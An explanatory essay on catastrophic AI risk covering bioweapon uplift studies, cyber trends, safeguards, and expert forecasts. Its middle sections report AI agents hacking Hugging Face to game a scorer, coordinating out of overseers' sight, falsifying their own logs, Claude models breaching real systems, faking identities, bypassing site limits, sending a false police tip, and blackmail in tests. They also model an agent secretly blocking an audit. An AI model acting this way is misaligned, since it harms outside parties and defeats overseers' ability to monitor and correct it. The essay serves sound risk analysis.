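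*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at Amazon, which involved no laboratory work. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used. The researchers counted help as material only if it was statistically significant and raised scores by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The model gave material help with radiological plans but not biological ones. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters until a retest found no material help. The clearest help was therefore with a type of attack that is dangerous but unlikely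 to cause a global catastrophe.

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also found that Beam gave novices no material help. But the trial was small, included no laboratory work, and had one participant whose result was far from the others, so it adds little to the evidence.

These studies support a modest version of the second premise. AI makes beginners much better at solving biological problems on a computer, but so far it has helped them only a little, if at all, in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that people with some training may gain more, because they can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Organised groups can also pool skills and equipment that a lone novice lacks.

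AI could also make attacks more harmful, even if it doesn't increase the number of people able to carry one out. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the genomes worked. No published study has described scientists successfully testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy says today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but expects that this could change as models built for biological research improve, according to Enikos' Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting.

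### Practical skill and materials

Many biologists think finding instructions was never the hard part of building a bioweapon. Abi Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone skilled and then failing repeatedly. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* adds that an attacker has to obtain materials, then make, grow, stabilise, test and release the agent, and every step has to work. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them work is less than 1%, so help with one or two changes little.

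The arithmetic is right, but it also implies that moderate help with every step is much more dangerous than excellent help with one. If AI raises the chance of success at one of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance rises from about 0.8% to 1.4%. If it raises the chance at all seven from 50% to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 8%. The calculation also allows only one try at each step. An attacker who could try each step twice, with a 50% chance each time, would have a 75% chance of passing each step and a 13% chance of completing all seven. Real attackers cannot always try again, because a failed release may alert the police and some failures give no sign of what went wrong.

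SecureBio's scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only foundational skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. It also supports Olvera, because only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks. Those nine also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to acquire.

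The need for practical skill is probably still the strongest reason to think that AI has not yet increased the number of capable attackers tenfold. It is a weaker reason for confidence about the next few years, because AI advice is improving and laboratory robots can already carry out some procedures from instructions that a model writes.

### Who would try

There is less terrorism than the available means would allow. David Manheim, who runs an organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that this is because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do seldom have the biological expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that few people have both the motive and the expertise, but worries that an AI would remove this protection by supplying the expertise. He expects that somebody would eventually use it.

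AI might also raise the share of capable people who are willing to cause a catastrophe. Most people who can work with dangerous pathogens today are scientists with careers, colleagues and a lot to lose. People who gain this ability through AI may have none of these, so the table's figure of one in a million could be too low for them, even if it is right for virologists.

Some groups have wanted to kill large numbers of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions that attack and reports a University of Cambridge study which found that Boko Haram militants had used several leading chatbots, in some cases to help design explosive devices. The study is good evidence that violent groups will use AI when it is useful to them, but not that they want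 a pandemic, which would kill their own supporters as well. Probably few people would want one, though nobody has a reliable count.

States have more skill and money than any cult, but also stronger reasons for restraint. RAND researchers judged that AI is unlikely to start a major war, because nuclear deterrence discourages aggression and leaders tend to manage crises. A government that released a contagious disease would also risk infecting its own population.

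Deterrence works less well if nobody can tell who attacked. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, thinks governments are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for a biological attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Deterrence also doesn't stop a state from developing weapons in secret, and a secret laboratory can have an accident. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have been trying to weaponise pathogens, and Enikos reports that some suspicious requests appeared to come from state laboratories. These requests suggest that governments might also misuse AI, though making a request is far short of building a weapon.

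### Defenders gain too

Software offers the best evidence of what happens when attackers and defenders both have AI. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded security flaws that year (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), more than twice the 48,150 that another tracker counted in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI with most of the increase.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit did not rise with the total. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, put it at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and Clubic reported about the same share in November. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited. He concludes that, for now, giving defenders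 access to stronger models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He leaves open whether attackers will exploit more flaws once such models are widely available.

But a steady share of a much larger total means more attacks. Clubic reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones by mid-November 2026. The figure for all of 2025 was 884, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, that is already a rise of 54%. Garrity had counted 495 in the first six months of 2026, so most of the year's total came after his reassuring analysis. Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

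None of these counts measures catastrophic risk directly. A third of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of the year were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a flaw in a blog counts the same as one in a power station. Some owners also cannot use the defenders' advantage, because finding a flaw protects a system only once someone fixes it. Clubic describes a refrigeration controller for supermarkets whose manufacturer stopped issuing repairs in March. Attackers tried to exploit newly published flaws in it within two hours.

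The defenders' advantage is probably smaller in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and has to be given to people one at a time. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but it can't do much to shorten the time needed to manufacture and deliver billions of doses.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic had run its own trials with a handful of novices, and the gains it saw contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to Zhang and colleagues. It was reasonable to act without proof of the danger, because an unnecessary filter does little harm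 compared with a pandemic.

Companies now use software that detects and blocks suspicious requests, and they vet people who want access to the most advanced biological abilities. How well these safeguards work is less clear. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The study used 2025 models, and the participants were answering test questions, some of which a filter might reasonably allow.

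Filters on a company's own service also can't prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the specialised biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They also describe a model whose developers left dangerous human viruses out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training.

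A digital design still has to be made into a physical substance, so companies that make DNA to order are well placed to provide another check. The United States imposed new rules on such orders in 2026. But many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can propose sequences that have the same function but look different.

RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each layer independently stopped half of all attacks, three layers would let through one in eight, and four would let through one in sixteen. Four such layers would therefore be needed to cancel the tenfold rise in the table's second row, while one good layer would cancel the weaker rise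 in the last row. In practice layers are not independent, since an attacker who uses a downloaded model avoids both the developer's filters and its monitoring of accounts.

### A pandemic is a pandemic, whoever planned it

A final objection builds on the view that AI misuse mostly multiplies existing risks. If disease surveillance and vaccines work against a virus whatever its origin, the objection goes, governments should spend their money on pandemic preparedness rather than on preventing AI misuse.

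Much of this is right, and Vermeer himself recommends better pandemic surveillance as a way to lower the chance of extinction, whatever the cause. But unlike in a natural outbreak, an attacker can release a disease in several cities at once or choose one to defeat the available vaccine. The cause also determines which preventive measures are useful. Limiting access to an AI model might stop an attack, but it wouldn't stop a virus from jumping from animals to people.

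Planned pandemics would also add to natural ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a severe natural pandemic occurs once every 50 years. Attacks at the rate in the table's second row, where newcomers are as skilled as experts, would raise the total to one severe pandemic every 20 years. At the rate in the last row, where most newcomers fail, the total would be one every 39 years.

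## How misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe

Misuse needs somebody who wants to do harm. A misaligned AI could do damage that nobody wanted, including its developers and its users. The argument that such damage could reach global scale has four premises:

1. Developers cannot yet reliably give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Some unintended goals reward a system for gaining resources and avoiding correction.
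3. AI systems will have enough ability and access to act on those goals at scale.
4. People will not notice or stop them in time.

All four premises have to hold for the same system at the same time. A chatbot that flatters its users meets only the first. Even a very capable system with a bad goal would do limited harm if its developers could see what it was doing and switch it off.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

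Developers train a frontier model by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than by programming its goals directly. This can reinforce an unintended goal if pursuing it also earns high scores. The agent in the coin experiment scored well by going to the coin's usual place, so nobody could tell from its scores that it had learned the wrong goal. Scorers also make mistakes. If an agent passes a test by cheating and nobody catches it, training makes cheating more common.

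The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is a reason to doubt that a more intelligent model would do what its developers meant just because it could work out what that was. Suppose an energy company puts an AI agent in charge of customer complaints and scores it on how many it closes. A very intelligent agent would know that the company wants satisfied customers, perhaps better than its managers do. But training has shaped it to close complaints, so it would mostly use its intelligence to close them in ways that look fine to the managers.

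The thesis is only that such a combination is possible. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which might well pull them towards ordinary human values, so the first premise needs evidence about actual systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, thinks this evidence already exists. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

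### Why very different goals can reward the same behaviour

The second premise draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that systems with very different final goals would often have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining money, computing power, and wider access, and avoiding being switched off.

Suppose the complaints agent closes 1,000 complaints a day over a 30-day month. After day 10, engineers will audit it, with a 50% chance that they find the problem and take it offline. If the agent leaves the audit alone, it would close 10,000 complaints before the audit and an average of 10,000 afterwards, for a total of 20,000. If it could secretly block the audit, it would close 30,000. Staying online therefore raises the agent's score, even though the score doesn't directly reward it.

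Blocking the audit is also risky. If the engineers would catch the attempt with probability *q*, and would then certainly take the agent offline on day 10, the expected total becomes 30,000 − 20,000*q*. If the agent instead leaves the audit alone and fails it with probability *r*, the expected total is 30,000 − 20,000*r*. Tampering therefore gives a higher expected total whenever *q* is smaller than *r*.

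The agents that most need correction have the strongest incentive to avoid it. An agent with a serious fault gains from tampering unless the engineers are nearly certain to catch the attempt, while a well-behaved agent, with *r* close to zero, has almost nothing to gain.

This calculation assumes that the agent plans over the whole month and that only the total matters to it. An agent with one short task would gain much less from staying online, and a developer might succeed in training an agent never to interfere with an audit. The premise therefore covers only some unintended goals.

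Models have behaved in self-preserving ways in tests, but the cause may be simpler than any such calculation. Anthropic found that frontier models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in scenarios its researchers made up. It later blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and it says newer models no longer do this, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, the tests are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models were following a familiar story about AI. The change in newer models would also suggest that developers can sometimes train such behavior away.

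### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models and data.

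Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, and it was usually the agents given those tasks that started looking for ways to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal solutions, because they expected it to check how they had reached their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the break-in was unnecessary, because OpenAI had never set up such a check and the agents had worked out passing answers within hours.

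This is strong evidence for the first premise. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the agents described it in their own reasoning as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in anyway. Their knowledge of the relevant ethics didn't determine what they did, which is roughly the possibility described by the orthogonality thesis.

The 90% also shows how AI failures can differ from human ones. Among 533 employees whose colleagues proposed breaking into another company, surely quite a few would have refused or told someone. Copies of the same few models share the same training, so they tend to fail in the same way at once. However, these agents had already spent hours among others discussing how to cheat, and most of the agents that OpenAI launched took no part.

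The evidence for the second premise is mixed. The agents gathered passwords, tools and access rights because these were useful for cheating, much as instrumental convergence would predict. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in falsifying the log of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify parts of it on a small scale. But whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people. They also showed little concern for their own survival, and some deliberately ruined their own runs so that the others could learn from the result.

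The main evidence for the fourth premise is that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents set up their main message board on 8 July and continued the attack until 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. Even afterwards, it was hard to establish what had happened, because the investigators had more than 1,000 very long records to read and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

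OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out some questions, including the two that matter most for catastrophic risk: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

### Anthropic's incidents

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

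In September Anthropic took this back. It now blames two kinds of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So its stated belief that it was in a simulation does not seem to explain what it did.

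These incidents support the first premise but offer little evidence for the second. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports a more troubling incident. During a test by AISI, the same model created fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic judged this severe overreach and dishonesty.

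On 9 October Anthropic reported a larger number of less serious cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not otherwise finish a task. In two cases, for instance, Claude Mythos 5 reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

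Not every incident in that report is misalignment. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of one form, but mistakenly submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in but didn't mention forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing example text, not trying to deceive anyone.

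The tip is better evidence for the fourth premise than for the first. Haiku submitted it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The department's spam filter had caught the tip, so it caused no harm. Anthropic took longer to find a break-in from January. It found the break-in only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. It then searched about 481 million records.

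### Tests that the models may recognise

Later Claude models behave much better in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

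Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When AISI tested a pre-release version, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

An extreme example shows why this matters. If a model suspected a test 96% of the time and never misbehaved when it did, an overall misbehavior rate of 3.1% would mean it misbehaved in about 78% of the remaining scenarios. This is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. The true rate outside tests could just as well be 3% or lower, and the sandbox results alone aren't enough to determine it.

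A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lead it to act harmfully. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that mistakes real systems for an exercise may therefore be more dangerous than one that makes the opposite mistake.

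Developers monitor their models as well as testing them. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. AISI adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

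In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about models' behavior in security tests left it less certain. In November it also rated Mythos 5.2 "low". Developers have an interest in rating their own risk as low, so an increase is more credible than a decrease would be.

### What the systems could do

The clearest trend supports the third of the four premises. AISI built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every attempt on it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few months later, succeeded in every run they completed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards.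 British officials warn that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but they think the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

AISI had earlier found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time was under five months by February and that newer models are improving faster still. AISI worries that AI's abilities could advance faster than the means of overseeing them, particularly if AI systems begin to build their successors.

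Access may matter more than hacking skill, because companies willingly let agents open files and run programs to make them useful. In April 2026 Anthropic described the danger as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. The harm could go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent helps test the next model and falsifies the results, the developers may release a model they would otherwise have held back, and then use it to test the one after.

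### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and ended within days. Several further steps would be needed to get from an attack like that to millions of deaths, and there is little or no evidence for each one.

- **A lasting aim.** The agents wanted to pass a test. Their project did outlive individual agents, since one agent took over from the agent that had founded the message board, but nothing suggests that it would have outlived the test. To seize power or resist correction for months, a system would need an aim that carries over from one task to the next.
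- **Somewhere to run.** The agents ran code on a hijacked outside machine, but frontier models themselves need large numbers of specialised chips. As long as they depend on the developer's computers, the developer can stop them by pulling the plug, once it knows that it should.
- **Physical reach.** A misaligned system would face the practical obstacles that RAND's researchers described, without a human attacker to help. It would have to recruit or trick people, or control enough machines to do without them.
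- **A failed response.** Hugging Face shut the agents out after a few days. For a catastrophe, the defenders would have to fail everywhere that mattered, even after the danger had become obvious.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that writers on the subject seldom explain, step by step, how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the four premises, where the phrases "at scale" and "in time" leave most of the difficulty unexplained. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because anyone describing how a more capable system would overcome an obstacle has to guess at methods that nobody has thought of yet.

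The incidents are still some evidence that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Two years ago, a sceptic could have objected that AI agents would not conspire, break into companies or falsify their own records, but agents have since done all three. Sceptics can still question whether agents could sustain such behaviour for long and whether they have enough physical power to cause a catastrophe. The first objection, at least, should weaken as agents take on longer jobs. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. It could equally be the first of many, which would give developers more chances to learn. A catastrophe might also happen without any attack, if humans gradually lose influence over important decisions.

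### Bad training and bad security

An essay in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 offers a more ordinary explanation of these events. Its two writers, long-standing critics of claims that technology leads to catastrophe, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the models learned to cheat because training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, a vast computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes a similar view of the Claude incidents, saying that Claude had internet access because a test was misconfigured, not because a model decided to break out.

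Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. Machines did not evolve, so in his view they will have no drive for self-preservation unless someone builds it in.

LeCun is probably right about instinct, but the complaints agent has no instinct either and still gains from avoiding the audit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in a 2019 debate, using the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a robot that goal with no safeguards. This is a good answer if engineers can make those safeguards work reliably. The first premise is about whether they can, so the two sides disagree less about drives than about how reliable training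 is.

The Breakthrough essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, since people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website. Separating misuse from misalignment removes that problem. The essay's claim that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards is harder to dispute. Anthropic's findings partly support it, since the filters on one of its commercial models would have blocked the three main Claude incidents. However, one of the October cases occurred while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, and the police tip came from a model already on sale.

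If bad scoring and insecure sandboxes explain the trouble, it should shrink as developers fix them, and the fall from 39% to about 3% in Anthropic's sandbox tests fits this explanation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who favor the other explanation doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic says that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, but also that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

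Software can do harm without having a will. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly from computer to computer. A design error made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of machines, a sizeable part of the internet at the time. The Breakthrough essay concedes that software need not be autonomous or self-aware to do terrible damage. Anthropic's April description of the danger doesn't assume that a model has a will either, since it concerns what the model does with its access.

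But the Morris worm did the same thing on every machine, so programmers could analyse it and write a fix within days. A system that planned its way around each new defence would be far harder to stop. It would need a fairly stable aim to do this, but not feelings or self-awareness. Whether AI systems have aims of their own therefore affects how bad the harm could get. Even without such aims, bad habits learned in training could cause many break-ins, but these need not add up to a long campaign against human control.

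There is some evidence of such aims. In tests, Anthropic has seen models act against a user's instructions for reasons the user had not given them, such as protecting another model. But researchers had set up those situations, and a model that protects another in one test may not have that aim in its next task.

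## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and what the estimates are worth

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so any estimate of its probability is a judgement. Some researchers split the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Others survey experts or run forecasting tournaments that reward careful work.

### Multiplying the steps

Take a catastrophe that misaligned AI causes before 2100. An invented chain might run as follows, where the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened:

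1. Developers build AI systems that could defeat human defences.
2. Companies or governments give those systems wide access to computers, money and machinery.
3. At least one system has a goal that rewards gaining power.
4. Its developers fail to notice in time.
5. Nobody else manages to stop it.
6. The damage kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

Someone who thinks each of the six steps is a little more likely than not, at 60%, gets an overall probability of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Someone who puts each step at 40% gets 0.4%, so a difference of 20 percentage points on each step makes one answer more than eleven times the other. At 80% a step, the answer would be 26%.

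The method only works if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. A system that has already fooled its developers would probably be good at fooling others, so a person might put 60% on step 5 after step 4 but only 30% on it in isolation. Using the lower figure would halve the result. The number of steps also affects the result. If a sceptic splits step 5 into three parts and gives each one 60%, the step as a whole falls from 60% to 22% without any new evidence. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so misuse would need a separate one.

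The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known chain of this kind, which Hadshar sets out in an overview written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith put 65% on advanced planning systems being feasible by 2070, 80% on strong incentives to use them, and 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He then put 65% on some of the systems seeking power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplied together, these give about 14%. His figure for an existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies a combined probability of a bit over a third for the remaining steps. A reader who finds 5% too high or too low can see which step they disagree with.

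### Asking people who know the subject

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question had no end date, so researchers thinking about the next 30 years and the next thousand could give different answers without disagreeing.

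Estimates depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the event, the median estimate among 89 people was 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts none raised theirs and 20% lowered it. People who go to such an event are hardly typical, and the question was about "unimpeded" AI development, which invites a higher answer.

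But ignorance can also lower estimates. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. The survey can't show whether the arguments persuade people who study them or whether people who are already worried choose to study them.

Close agreement among estimates wouldn't show that they were right either. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. But the models had probably learned from many of the same polls and essays, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent estimates. They named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers, and hardly any chose malicious use, although most official accounts of the danger include it.

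### The tournament behind the Lancet figures

In the Lancet Commission's report, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will kill at least 10% of people by 2100 are 2.1% and 12%. After rounding, all four figures match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar reports those results as 0.38% and 3% for extinction and 2.13% and 12% for the catastrophe. The Commission's figures are therefore almost certainly four years old. The participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, according to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*

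The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, only 32 of whom specialised in AI, according to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's written case and revised its forecasts. The best comments won prizes of $1,000.

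Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher for getting closer. The method assumes that people who weigh evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude. High scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who have often compared forecasts.

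The 3% is not very solid either, since it is the median estimate of just 29 AI experts. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, so the experts were probably more worried than AI specialists in general before anyone made an argument.

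### Why debate did not bring the groups together

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the two groups would converge on good predictions, but few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to narrow the disagreement, this time with 22 people, 11 from each side. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't what kept them apart. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had told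 them.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. Both groups looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would narrow the gap between their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find AI systems capable of copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

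Over the next thousand years, though, the groups gave fairly similar odds of some severe harm from AI, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about 2100.

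That record is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate for 2100, though it can't show whose estimate to believe. In a follow-up survey, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% when they assumed that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under the same assumption, AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are better starting points for anyone who now finds that assumption likely.

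### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Giving the two scenarios equal odds and ignoring everything in between yields 6%, half the figure that AI experts gave in 2022. The panels had different members and faced different questions, so this is weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

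One result in the same survey reverses the usual pattern. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62%. Superforecasters think AI is likely to do harm, but they doubt that the harm will grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

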